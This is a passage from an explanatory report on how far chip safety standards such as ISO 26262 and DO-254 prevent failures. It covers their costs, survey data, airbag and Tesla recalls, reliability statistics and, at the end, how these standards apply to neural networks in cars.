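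Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that its software had too little protection of its own, such as triple copies of critical data. He says this is conjecture, as Airbus had released no further details. It would explain why going back to L103+ solved the problem, but so would other mistakes in L104, such as keeping an important value in unprotected memory for longer.

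Daniels also takes an upset so soon after the release of L104 as a sign that particle strikes are common and that most aircraft systems survive them without anyone noticing. One incident is weak evidence for this, although the error rates estimated for the November storm also suggest it.

If Airbus is right about L104, new software changed the possible effects of a particle strike, even though the chip was no more likely to be hit than before. Any software update to an approved design can add a critical value, remove a cross-check or move data to memory without error correction. An engineer who regards radiation as a hardware problem might overlook these effects and not repeat the radiation analysis after an update.

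Ordinary testing would probably miss such a mistake. A bit that flips once in 170 hours at cruising altitude would flip about once in 51,000 hours on the ground, or almost six years of continuous running. Developers therefore need to inject the faults themselves or put the computer in a particle beam while it runs the new software.

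## What compliance costs and why the cost has risen

Complying with ISO 26262 or DO-254 adds engineering work from requirements to final testing, and the safety mechanisms take up space on every chip sold. Reliable figures for the total cost are scarce, but it is easier to identify what the money pays for and which costs grow fastest as chips become more complex.

### Where the money goes

| Cost | What it pays for | What makes it grow |
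|---|---|---|
| Requirements and documents | Writing, reviewing and tracing requirements | Number of requirements |
| Independent verification | Engineers who did not design the chip | Requirements, and interactions between blocks |
| Fault simulation | Computers, software licences and the study of undecided faults | Number of gates |
| Tool qualification | Testing the tools or checking their output | Number of tools and versions |
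| Outside assessment | Assessors, audits and the corrections they ask for | Number of authorities and customers |
| Safety mechanisms | Extra silicon and power | Size of the protected circuits, and number of chips sold |
| Delay | Salaries in the meantime, and lost sales | Errors and failed audits late in the project |

Suppose a company replaces a chip that has 300 requirements, 1 million gates and 10 blocks with one that has twice as many of each. Writing and tracing the requirements takes about twice as long. Simulating every possible fault takes about four times as long, because there are twice as many faults and each run has twice as much logic to simulate. Simulating only a sample of the faults takes about twice as long, because the sample hardly grows with the chip. But the number of pairs of blocks that could disturb each other rises from 45 to 190. Many of those pairs will turn out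 to be unconnected, but the engineers have to find out which ones.

These interactions are hard to test because each block can work correctly on its own. For example, a power-saving block might switch off a memory's clock while a self-test is reading that memory. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes products that fail this way even after engineers have reached coverage targets and completed formal proofs. Often different teams own the blocks, and nobody has written down what each team assumes about the others.

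Most compliance costs arise once per design, so the cost per unit is higher for aircraft equipment, which sells in small numbers. A $5 million compliance cost would add $5,000 to each of 1,000 aircraft units but only $1 to each of 5 million car chips. Extra silicon adds a cost to every chip, so the total rises with the number sold. For example, seven check bits for every 32-bit word make a memory about 22% larger. If that adds 20 cents to a chip, the total is $200 for the aircraft units and $1 million for the car chips.

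The team's experience also has a large effect on cost. Lange's *Estimating the effort and cost of a DO-254 program* ranks it above every other factor, followed by the DAL. Highly experienced teams can be several times as productive as new ones. Lange was then marketing and sales director of Logicircuit, which sells DO-254 services, but the ranking draws on the company's own projects and is plausible. DO-254 sets objectives without explaining how to meet them, so a new team often learns from failed audits.

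### What the industry surveys found

The largest body of data comes from Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools and commissions regular surveys from Wilson Research Group. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on ASICs or other integrated circuits and 284 on FPGAs.

According to Siemens EDA, 5% of the first group reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. First-silicon success means that the first manufactured version is good enough for production. Otherwise, the company has to correct the design and pay for another version, usually with new masks. Verification took an average of 49% of project time for integrated circuits and 51% for FPGAs.

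The decline began earlier. Siemens (2024) gave a success rate of 24% for the 2022 survey. Delays also became more common. Siemens' *Part 12* reported that 66% of integrated-circuit projects were behind schedule in 2022, and Semiconductor Engineering reported 75% for 2024.

These figures cover all chips, including many that are not safety-critical. Siemens' *Part 1* found that 42% of FPGA projects followed a safety standard or guideline in 2022. Safety work took 25% to 50% of project time on FPGAs, according to Payne's *The State of FPGA Functional Verification* (2023), and less than 25% on integrated circuits, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*.

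Siemens' *Key Functional Safety Insights from the 2020 Wilson Research Survey* (2020) reported a median share of 30% to 40% for FPGAs and 20% to 30% for ASICs. Participants ranked safety analysis, such as the FMEDA, as harder than fault injection. The percentage ranges are too broad to show whether the share rose between 2020 and 2022. In the headline result for 2026, which combines safety with security, most participants had requirements for one or both.

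The surveys have other weaknesses. Participants report on their own projects, and a company that sells verification tools benefits if verification looks difficult, though Siemens left its customer list out of the 2022 sample. Engineers may also repeat what they have read. Siemens' *Part 3* warns against asking them directly how much effort verification takes, because so many papers begin by putting it at 70%.

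A change in recruitment also makes it unsafe to compare the 2022 survey results directly with those from later years. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) reports that participants came from industry lists until 2022 and from an outside sample provider from 2024. But Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes a random sample from industry lists for 2024 too, so the date of the change is uncertain.

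The fall from 14.4% to 5% is too large for chance alone to explain, although the 5% represents only 16 of 320 people. A change in the mix of participants could explain part of it, since more of them worked on processors and AI accelerators in 2026. Harry Foster, chief scientist for verification at Siemens, says in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2026) that the data do not establish what caused the decline.

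The best evidence of rising cost is the number of engineers. Between 2007 and 2022, when recruitment stayed the same, demand for verification engineers on integrated circuits grew by 6.2% a year and demand for design engineers by 2.7%, according to Siemens' *Part 8*. At those rates, demand after 15 years is about 2.5 times its initial level for verification engineers and about 1.5 times for design engineers. In 2022, design engineers also spent 49% of their time on verification.

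Much of this growth would have happened without any safety standard. Siemens' *Part 7* reports that 52% of projects had an embedded processor in 2004 and 74% in 2022, so the hardware has more software to interact with. Safety requirements add to the work, and the circuits that meet them can contain errors too. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reported that safety, security, reliability and yield errors were a growing cause of repeat versions in 2024, while the share due to logic errors was stable or falling.

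### How much more a compliant chip costs

No government or academic study seems to have measured how much either standard adds to the cost of a chip, and no good public series tracks that cost over time. The usual figures come from companies that sell tools or advice.

Lange (2008), who worked for the tool company Mentor Graphics at the time, put the cost increase at 25% to 400% in *DO-254 Compliance* without giving a source. *DO-254 Explained*, from the tool company Cadence, cites unnamed industry sources for a project costing "1.5X to 4X more". Both blame the highest figures mainly on inexperience and poor preparation. *DO-254 Costs Versus Benefits*, from the consultancy AFuzion, likewise says many first-time developers spend two or three times as much as experienced ones. For safety standards in general, Siemens claimed in 2020 that safety work affects the schedule by a factor of 1.5 to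 5, based on conversations with customers and other industry data.

The survey results suggest a smaller increase in cost. If safety work takes 25% of a project, and the rest would have taken just as long without it, the standard adds about 33% to the project's length. If safety work takes 50%, the standard adds 100%. A 400% increase would mean that safety work took 80% of the project, well above the ranges in the surveys. The comparison is rough, because engineers may count some safety work as ordinary verification, and an increase in time may not match the increase in cost. Still, 33% to 100% is a more reasonable guess for a typical FPGA project than 400%, which may be realistic for a team's first attempt.

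Figures for DO-178C, the companion standard for aircraft software, are no firmer. The consultant Hilderman (2014) estimated in *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* that the previous edition had raised certification costs by 20% to 40%. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software verification tool, cites a cost of more than $25 million and at least five years for a complex DAL A system. It also gives a rate of 3 to 12 lines of code per developer per day and a cost of about $100 a line. At three lines a day, an engineer would cost only $300 a day, too little for a US aerospace company, so the cost per line fits only the faster end of the range.

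### Re-approving a small change

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use the heartbeat monitor, already approved at DAL A, with a new actuator. The new power electronics need 1.1 ms to remove the current instead of 0.9 ms. To stay within the 2 ms limit, an engineer proposes cutting the time for detecting a lost heartbeat from 1 ms to 0.8 ms. In the HDL code, this means changing one number from 10,000 to 8,000, but the change sets off a long series of tasks:

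1. **Find everything the change affects.** The trade association AIA (2022) describes the preferred approach, which is to list the direct changes and then the areas that nobody intends to change but that may be affected. Here the engineers discover a problem. Pulses arrive every 0.4 ms, so one missing pulse leaves a gap of 0.8 ms, and the chip might now cut the power after a single lost pulse. They choose 8,800 ticks instead. Detection, switching and removing the current then take 0.88 + 0.01 + 1.1 = 1.99 ms.
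2. **Classify the change.** A change with no appreciable effect on airworthiness is minor, and anything else is major. The FAA (2009) explained in a draft circular that the class determines the approval process and how closely the agency gets involved.
3. **Update the records.** The engineers rewrite the requirement and its test, have someone independent validate the requirement, and review the new code.
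4. **Rebuild the chip.** The place-and-route tool may move gates that have nothing to do with the timer, so the engineers check the timing of the whole chip again. They may also need a newer version of the tool.
5. **Repeat the tests.** They rerun the simulations, check the code coverage and test the physical chip.
6. **Get approval for the aircraft.** As Lange noted in 2008, approval covers a component only in one specific system on one specific aircraft. A second aircraft model needs its own approval.

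Under CD-12, the FAA's objective on reused hardware, a change to the design environment alone can invalidate the earlier evidence. The new tool version in step 4 could therefore cause extra work even if the code stayed the same.

If all this takes 800 hours at $150 an hour, changing one number costs $120,000. Correcting a second small error at the same time might add only $10,000, so a company has good reason to save up corrections and tell users to work around known errors in the meantime. It may also stock up on an old FPGA before production ends, because a replacement would need another approval.

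The same rules give companies a reason to keep designs that predate DO-254. CD-12 covers hardware approved before the authority began using the standard. If nothing relevant has changed, the developer can rely on the earlier approval. A developer that modifies the design, even to make the chip safer, may have to bring it up to current objectives.

Leaving an old design alone is often sensible, because engineers know its weaknesses and any change can introduce new ones. In the heartbeat example, the analysis caught a mistake that could have shut down a working actuator. The cost becomes harmful when it stops a company from making an improvement that everyone agrees is worthwhile. Lange advised designing any component that might be reused to the highest level from the start, but then the company pays for evidence it may never need.

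In the car industry, a modified part also needs an impact analysis under ISO 26262, but the company usually approves the result itself. It therefore does not have to wait for an authority unless the change affects the vehicle's type approval.

### Lighter rules for lower risks

Regulators have reduced the cost mainly by limiting where the full process applies. The committee wrote DO-254 for all electronic hardware, from components to complete units. According to Lange, the industry thought this would be very expensive, and in 2005 the FAA applied the standard only to complex custom devices at DAL A to C. Later FAA research considered testing sufficient for circuit boards because they are not complex enough to need the full process.

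For simple custom devices, the FAA accepts less documentation if the developer verifies every function. This also encourages good design, because a company that puts a heartbeat monitor on its own small chip can test it completely. Inside a large processor, the monitor would share power, clocks and memory with the rest of the chip.

The FAA does not require DAL D hardware to follow its circular and offers optional best practices instead. This focuses effort on hardware whose failure would do more harm, but it relies on the original classification being right.

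For small aircraft, a specification from the standards body ASTM (2022) lets applicants verify complete systems when conventional development assurance has not covered their software and electronics. It is aimed at the two lowest certification levels, which cover aeroplanes with up to six passengers. This cheaper route could help owners afford safer equipment, but tests on a complete system cannot reach every state inside a complex chip.

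### Whether paperwork displaces engineering

Critics of avionics certification object to how authorities judge evidence as well as how much they require. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) reviews complaints that software audits are subjective and unpredictable and that parts of the process lack automation. A contributor to Avionics News (2015) complained that inspectors who cannot evaluate an alteration tend to classify it as major "just in case". A company that cannot predict what an auditor will accept has a reason to produce more documents than the engineering work requires.

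Lange offers indirect evidence that audits are expensive. Military programmes usually need less effort than civil ones, partly because they face less audit scrutiny. But they also tend to use lower DALs or relaxed requirements, so audits account for only part of the difference.

The argument for the paperwork is that writing things down exposes mistakes. The engineers in the example found the problem with the 0.8 ms limit because they had to list what the change affected, and one of them had recorded why the limit was 1 ms. Without that record, a new engineer might have thought 10,000 was arbitrary.

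Records have much less value when a company writes them for an auditor after the work is done. Lange says a leading cause of failed audits is that companies leave traceability until the end and give it to a junior employee. By then the chip is finished, so a missing requirement is expensive to fix.

Payne reports survey figures showing that verification engineers on FPGA projects in 2022 spent 47% of their time debugging, 36% building and running tests, 11% planning tests and 6% on everything else. These figures do not suggest that documents take up most of their time, but most of the projects followed no safety standard, and some documentation probably falls under planning and testing. To test the critics' claim fairly, researchers would need to compare the hours spent on each kind of record with the errors found through it, and such data do not seem to be public.

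Automation can reduce the clerical work. *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) reports about 50% less effort than the industry average for DAL C software. But the developers built a small prototype and met only selected objectives, which they chose partly because tools could automate them, so the savings would be smaller for full certification.

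AI is already common in chip verification. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants used AI or machine learning beyond trials, mostly for debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across the process. Higher productivity was among the benefits they named most often, yet verification still took half of project time. For safety work, the most useful tools would show engineers a missing requirement or test while they can still change the design. A tool that only fills in the trace table at the end would save money on the audit without making the chip safer.

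## How well the standards have prevented failures in service

Nobody has measured how much ISO 26262 or DO-254 reduces failures in service. To measure it directly, researchers would have to compare the rate of dangerous failures per hour of operation in chips developed under the standard with the rate in comparable chips that do similar jobs but were developed without it.

Suppose chips developed without the standard fail dangerously 20 times per billion hours, and the standard halves that rate. Researchers would need to observe about 70 failures to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That would take about 2.3 billion hours in each group, which a million cars running 500 hours a year would accumulate in under five years. In aircraft, where the target for catastrophic failures is one per billion hours, detecting a fall from two to one would take about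 23 billion hours in each group. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 7,000 years to accumulate that many.

A study of whether ISO 26262 reduces failures in car chips would be large but possible, if researchers could find chips developed without it to compare against. Few carmakers would now buy a new steering chip developed without the standard, and chips from before its publication in 2011 differ from current ones in size, technology and use. Companies also hold the failure records and have commercial and legal reasons not to share them.

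### Attempts to test safety standards

In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA found little compelling evidence that software standards, including DO-178C and ISO 26262, work. They describe relying on an untested standard as an experiment in which developers build a system and only later find out whether it is safe. Unless someone plans what data to collect, the experiment is unlikely to show whether the standard helped. Most of their reasoning applies equally to chips.

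The standards are hard to evaluate partly because they do not define success. ISO 26262, for example, offers guidance to "help avoid" risk, which is too vague to test. Participants at a May 2014 workshop discussed several things that "working" could mean (Graydon and Holloway, 2015). A standard might reduce uncertainty about a finished design, because each required check catches some errors that the others miss. It might prevent specific mistakes that caused past accidents. It might also keep incompetent companies out of the market, or give officials the leverage to insist on a safer design.

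Each of these effects would need different evidence. If a standard mainly keeps out bad companies, comparing good companies with and without it would show no benefit. Several participants thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards.

Smaller studies could answer part of the question. John McDermid proposed studying whether standards work better at higher integrity levels. For DO-254, researchers could compare the errors that surface in DAL A and DAL C chips of similar size. This comparison would not require chips developed without the standard. However, companies may put their best engineers on DAL A projects, which would make the standard look more effective than it is.

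An experiment could avoid that bias by randomly assigning half the teams to verify a chip to DO-254 and half to use ordinary commercial methods. Researchers could plant errors in the HDL code and count how many each team finds, much as Graydon and Holloway mention doing to test inspections of source code. But professional engineers are hard to recruit for long studies, and a result from a small test chip might not hold for a large one.

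### Bugs that escape into production

The closest existing comparison comes from the Wilson Research Group surveys that Siemens commissions. In 2016, 2018 and 2020, they compared safety-critical projects with others. For FPGAs, the surveys asked whether any "non-trivial" bug had escaped into production. For ASICs and other integrated circuits, the measure was first-silicon success. The figures for all projects in 2016 come from Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017) and those for safety-critical projects from Siemens' *Safety-Critical Verification in DO-254*:

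| 2016 survey | All projects | Safety-critical projects |
|---|---|---|
| FPGA projects with an escaped bug | 78% | 75% |
| Integrated-circuit projects with first-silicon success | 33% | 28% |

Safety-critical projects did slightly better on FPGAs and slightly worse on integrated circuits. The first column includes the safety-critical projects, so the gap between them and the other projects is somewhat wider than the table shows. For example, if half of the FPGA projects were safety-critical, 81% of the others had an escaped bug.

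Harry Foster of Siemens concluded in Siemens' *Conclusion* to both the 2018 and 2020 surveys that a process adopted to ensure safety "does not necessarily ensure quality". Among FPGA projects of all kinds, 84% had at least one escaped bug in 2018, according to *FPGA playing verification catch-up as bugs escape* (Dempsey, 2018), and 87% did in 2024, according to Verification Academy's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report*.

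The figures support Foster's careful wording, but not the stronger claim that safety standards fail to reduce bugs, partly because the two groups of designs differ. As Foster notes, many safety features are complex and add to the verification work. Suppose that other designs average 1.5 escaped bugs per project. If bugs escape at random, 78% of those projects would have at least one. Suppose also that safety-critical designs would average 3 under an ordinary process, because of their extra circuits, and that the standard removes half of those bugs. Both groups would then have the same 78% escape rate, despite the standard's effect.

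Safety features can themselves contain bugs. Foster's *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* lists flaws in safety features at 8% in its breakdown of what caused bugs to escape verification. Projects could report more than one type of flaw.

An escaped bug is also not necessarily dangerous. It might put the wrong code in a maintenance log, shut down a motor that should have kept running, or let a wing actuator move after its processor has failed. The survey question does not distinguish between these cases, although the standards exist mainly to prevent the third.

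First-silicon success is an even weaker measure of safety, because a company that misses an error in its first chips might sell them and report success. A more careful company would find the same error and pay for a corrected version, which protects its customers but counts as a failure on this measure. The 28% figure therefore reflects cost and delay, and is very weak evidence about failures in service.

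The group of safety-critical projects is also loosely defined. It covers any project that claimed to follow a safety standard, including medical device projects, and combines the strictest safety levels with the most lenient. The share of FPGA projects in this group fell from 56% in 2018 to 40% in 2020, and Foster suspected that the 2018 figure was an anomaly.

In both the 2018 and 2020 surveys, FPGA projects with no escaped bugs had adopted more verification techniques than projects with escaped bugs, and the difference was statistically significant. This suggests that a team's verification practices matter more than the standard it claims to follow. However, the difference may arise because well-run teams both adopt more techniques and make fewer mistakes. Foster also could not measure how well teams used the techniques.

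### The airbag chip that failed in crashes

Recall files describe how a fault got past the checks in more detail than surveys do. They cover only failures, so they cannot show how often the checks succeed.

One of the most serious cases involves an airbag control unit from the parts supplier ZF-TRW. Its custom chip, the DS84, handles crash-sensor signals and the commands to fire the airbags. In some severe crashes, damaged wiring short-circuited and sent a burst of negative voltage into the chip. This could destroy the chip before the firing command arrived and prevent the airbags from inflating. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, investigated about 12.3 million vehicles from six carmakers. Its *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation, links 8 deaths and 14 injuries to known failures of this kind.

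The danger depended heavily on the circuitry and wiring around the chip, so an engineer could not have judged it by examining the chip alone. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2019), written when the investigation widened, the recalled Hyundai and Kia cars had the least protective circuitry. The recalled Fiat Chrysler cars had a middle level of protection, and their chips had failed only where the sensor wires ran across the front of the car. But NHTSA also suspected the fault in crashes of two Toyota Corollas with higher levels of protection.

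ISO 26262 did not apply to the original design. TRW Automotive's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 18E-043* (2024) dates production of the units from December 2009, and the standard's first edition, published in 2011, exempted systems already in production. But carmakers kept fitting the units to new models until 2019. A company that followed the standard for one of those models should have analysed whether the old unit suited the new car.

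Validation would have been the most useful step. TRW says the voltages were outside the vehicle manufacturers' specifications, so a chip could pass every test against its requirements and still fail in a crash. Engineers needed to ask what voltages a crash could put on the wires. They should also have asked this when analyzing dependent failures, because the crash that made the airbag necessary also destroyed the chip. They could then have measured the voltage on damaged wiring and applied it to the unit in a laboratory.

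ISO 26262 might not have prompted the engineers to consider crash-damaged wiring. In a study for NHTSA, *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, Van Eikema Hommes (2016) observed that existing process standards did not explicitly address how the environment affects a vehicle over its life. A team can follow every step of such a standard and still omit damaged wiring from the conditions it considers.

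The standard's failure-rate target would not have revealed the problem either. If the 12.3 million vehicles each ran 500 hours a year for five years, they ran about 31 billion hours in total. Even if each of the 22 known deaths and injuries came from a separate failure, the rate would be 0.7 failures per billion hours (FIT), far below the 10 FIT that ISO 26262 allows for random faults at ASIL D. An airbag is idle for almost all of those hours, so its failure rate per hour can be low even if it fails when someone needs it.

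The true number of failures may be higher. NHTSA found one of the Corolla crashes by monitoring the websites of companies that sell wrecked cars for insurers, and ZF identified the other. The agency had received no owner's complaint about either crash. Investigators also could not read the control units from the two crashes because of the fault.

### Two Tesla recalls

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-002* (2025) concerns a much newer design, the car computer in 239,382 cars built in 2023 and 2024. When the car powered up, current could flow backwards through the computer board and short-circuit it. The driver then lost the rear-view camera. The news site Electrek pointed out that the whole computer fails, and that Tesla named only the camera because US safety rules require one. By the end of 2024, Tesla had counted 887 warranty claims and knew of no collisions or injuries.

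Each broken board could easily have looked like a random hardware fault. Tesla traced the failures to a combination of particular software versions, particular hardware and cold weather, and prevented further failures by changing the power-up sequence in software. Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) gives the cause as "inadequate software design" in *Vehicle Safety / Pollution Recall Campaign in Japan* (2025). The fault was systematic and caused permanent physical damage. If a company counted such boards in its return statistics without finding the cause, it would overestimate the random failure rate and leave the design error in place.

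The computer came long after 2011, so ISO 26262 applied to any of its functions that were safety-related. US law did not require Tesla to follow the standard, and carmakers rarely publish their safety cases, so outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla did. Testing the hardware and software together was the step most likely to catch the fault. Engineers would have needed to start each hardware version in the cold with each software release, check that the computer started, and measure the current. An impact analysis could have shown that they needed to repeat those tests whenever the power-up sequence changed.

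Tesla noticed a rise in computer replacements on 21 November 2024 and began sending out the correction on 18 December. Fiat Chrysler announced the first airbag recall in 2016, and NHTSA closed its investigation eight years later. A computer that fails when the driver starts the car soon shows up in warranty claims, but an airbag chip can have the same weakness for years without anyone noticing.

A second Tesla recall, covering the power steering in 376,241 cars from the 2023 model year, is an example of a protection working. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-092* (2025), excess voltage could damage the components that drive the steering motor. If this happened while the car was moving, the power assistance continued and a warning appeared. Once the car stopped, the assistance could cut out and stay off when the driver set off again. Tesla knew of 3,012 warranty claims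 that were or might be related to the fault, but no crashes.

Those claims amount to a very high failure rate. All the cars dated from 2023, so none was more than two years old by January 2025. At 500 hours a year each, together they had run for at most about 380 million hours. If every claim was related, the steering electronics failed at about 8,000 FIT. Most of those failures probably did no immediate harm because of the way the system shut down. ISO 26262 recommends a limit of 100 FIT at ASIL B, the level Becker and colleagues gave to sudden loss of assistance. But that limit covers only random faults that violate the safety goal, so a design's calculated failure rate could meet it even if the design had this fault.

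The steering also fell within the scope of ISO 26262, and again Tesla's use of the standard is not public. Tests with high voltages on the motor drive could have revealed the damage. The hazard analysis matters too, because Tesla and a regulator outside the United States disagreed about how dangerous the fault was. Tesla emphasised that drivers could still steer by hand, while the regulator worried that the extra effort might surprise them. Van Eikema Hommes had suggested specific experiments to improve controllability ratings. A trial in which ordinary drivers set off from a junction without knowing that the steering assistance had failed would have given both sides better evidence.

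### What failure-free hours can prove

A record of no recalls and no known failures is stronger evidence that a chip is reliable the more hours the chip has run. If a chip fails at random at a constant rate, the probability that it runs for a given time without failing is e<sup>−rate × hours</sup>. This falls to 5% when the rate multiplied by the hours is about 3. After a failure-free period, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 divided by the number of hours.

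The older 737s had flown 200 million hours without the processor fault that the FAA simulated for the 737 MAX. With no failures in that time, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by 200 million, or 1.5 failures per 100 million hours. That is an excellent record, but the limit is still 15 times too high to demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year |
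|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 10 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 100 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

A single failure raises the last requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. The calculation holds only if the design and its use stay the same and someone notices every failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether better methods could avoid such long tests. They found that extrapolating from the rate at which engineers find and correct errors still requires too much testing. Another method runs several separately written programs and compares their answers. This works only if the programs fail independently, and to confirm that at such low failure rates, engineers would have to test a pair of them for as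 long as a single program with the same reliability target.

Littlewood likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. In 1993, he and Lorenzo Strigini gave a simple explanation. If engineers know only that a system has run for a certain time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. For example, a system that had run for 200 million hours without failure would have about an even chance of lasting another 200 million.

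Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a developer who does only what a standard requires may miss a chance to reduce risk. Many chips have targets far looser than one in a billion, and for those a few million hours of relevant service can be strong evidence.

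Engineers usually also have evidence from the development process, and Littlewood and Strigini have both worked on combining it with the service record. Suppose that, before a chip enters service, its requirements, reviews and tests justify 90% confidence that the design contains no dangerous errors. The remaining 10% is the chance that it does contain one. An error that caused frequent failures would almost certainly have appeared within 200 million hours, and one that causes rare failures adds little to the failure rate. Whatever the error's frequency, the expected failure rate after 200 million failure-free hours is at most about 0.2 per billion hours, which meets the aviation target. Initial confidence of 65% would also be enough to meet it.

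This is probably the best statistical argument for a development standard, because reviews and records could provide confidence that flying hours alone cannot. But the result depends on the initial figure of 90% or 65%, and nobody has measured how much confidence in a chip is justified by following DO-254 at DAL A. The calculation is also much less reassuring for passengers on the early flights, who have to rely almost entirely on the development process.

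### Why flying is so safe

Supporters of the standards often point to aviation's safety record. Commercial aviation had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown (Downer, 2017, *Book Review*). Clearfield and Tilcsik (2018) reported in *Why flying is safer than ever* that no one had died in a US commercial airline accident since 2013. Graydon and Holloway quote a researcher who claimed that standards-based approaches had "lowered accident rates dramatically" in industries such as aviation. They reject the argument because a third factor, such as careful developers, could explain both compliance and safe operation, and because nobody has properly measured the correlation.

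Accident rates had already been falling for decades when the FAA recognised DO-254 in 2005, which is also a reason not to give the standard much of the credit. It is plausible that chips have since taken over more of the work of flying and that the record would have become worse without DO-254. The accident rate alone cannot confirm this, because no comparable airline industry adopted the same chips without the standard.

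Redundancy keeps most random faults from causing accidents, but it offers little protection against a shared cause, such as the identical filters in the Qantas computers. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) opens with a June 1982 flight on which volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747. Downer argues that regulators' reliance on redundancy leads to imperfect predictions of how systems will behave in practice.

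**Changing designs slowly** helps with the errors that redundancy misses. Downer (2016) argued in *The Aviation Paradox* that nobody can calculate the reliability of a completely new airliner in advance, and that forecasts prove accurate because new airliners closely resemble old ones. Engineers have learned from millions of flights which parts of a design cause trouble. Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied to provide the same experience. The 2025 A320 incident fits this explanation, since it followed a new software release on a long-established aircraft.

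**Incident reporting** lets airlines use that experience to remove a weakness before it kills anyone, because they investigate near misses as well as accidents. After Qantas 72, for example, Airbus redesigned the filter even though the failure was within the permitted rate. NHTSA's search of salvage websites suggests that the car industry has no equivalent for a chip that fails in one crash out of many thousands.

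Conservative engineers may also deserve some credit, whatever standard they follow. Clearfield and Tilcsik attribute the record more to smart management and design than to technological breakthroughs or strict government policy. This fits the view at the NASA researchers' workshop that the best teams do not need a standard. But travellers also depend on less capable teams, which a standard may help most.

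These explanations overlap, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Certification is one reason that designs change slowly, because the cost of re-approving a chip discourages changes. Traceability records help investigators find out why a component failed, and independent review makes it easier for an engineer to resist a manager's pressure to rush.

Slow change and learning from incidents together seem to best explain the long-term improvement, because both began well before DO-254 and can reveal errors nobody predicted. *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, in the MIT Press Reader, presents Downer's argument that such errors matter more as reliability targets rise. Once engineers have dealt with the failures they can foresee, more of the remaining risk comes from combinations of circumstances nobody thought to test. A process standard can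 make engineers look harder for those combinations, but they can still learn from service experience about ones they would never have imagined.

Regulators could test part of this with existing data. Aircraft manufacturers must report certain failures to the authorities, and certification records give the DAL of each custom device. The FAA or EASA could link the two to carry out McDermid's comparison and see whether DAL A chips have fewer design errors than DAL C chips of similar size and age. They could also check whether errors cluster in the first years after a new design or update, as the slow-change explanation predicts. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted broker combine and anonymise companies' data, which could make manufacturers more willing to supply the details.

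## Lessons for mandatory checks of AI systems before release

Cars and aircraft increasingly use neural networks, which learn from examples. To build one that recognises pedestrians, engineers give a training program millions of labelled images, and the program adjusts the network's numerical weights until most of the answers are right. Two of the main methods for checking a chip's design don't work on such a network. No one can write a complete requirement for what a pedestrian looks like. Code coverage also means very little, because the network does much the same calculations whatever is in the image, so one photograph of an empty road can execute nearly all of its code.

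### Machine learning in cars and aircraft

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so it does not apply when a neural network works as designed but misses a pedestrian. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI in production vehicles. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 but lists two preliminary revision projects as abandoned, so developers still use the 2024 text.

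*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A network has to recognise whether the car is on a motorway, and it may wrongly offer the feature on a similar road running beside one. The engineers rate the hazard S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6, one short of ASIL A, so ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because people could be hurt and the driver might not prevent it.

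Most of the derived requirements are numerical limits. The network must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, and its accuracy may vary by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas. If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 ms. Another requirement allows only one wrong classification in ten hours. These figures are illustrative, but the two error limits differ widely. If the network classifies the road five times a second, 99% accuracy allows 180 errors an hour, which is 1,800 times the rate allowed by the ten-hour limit. Before testing, someone has to decide whether an "error" is one wrong reading or one wrong offer to the driver.

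ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for two-way links between each AI safety requirement and the requirements on the data. An engineer can trace "works on wet roads" to images of wet roads, but not to a line of code. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists completeness and independence among the properties the data should have. A dataset with no images of wet roads is incomplete. If the test images come from the same drives as the training images, they are not independent, and the network may score well only because it has seen nearly identical scenes.

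These links are weaker evidence than the ones in a chip's trace table. A reviewer can read the code of the heartbeat timer and see that it counts to 10,000, but adding wet roads to the training data does not guarantee that the network has learned to handle them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole car into testable error rates for the AI part. Nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but can prompt the driver to take over.

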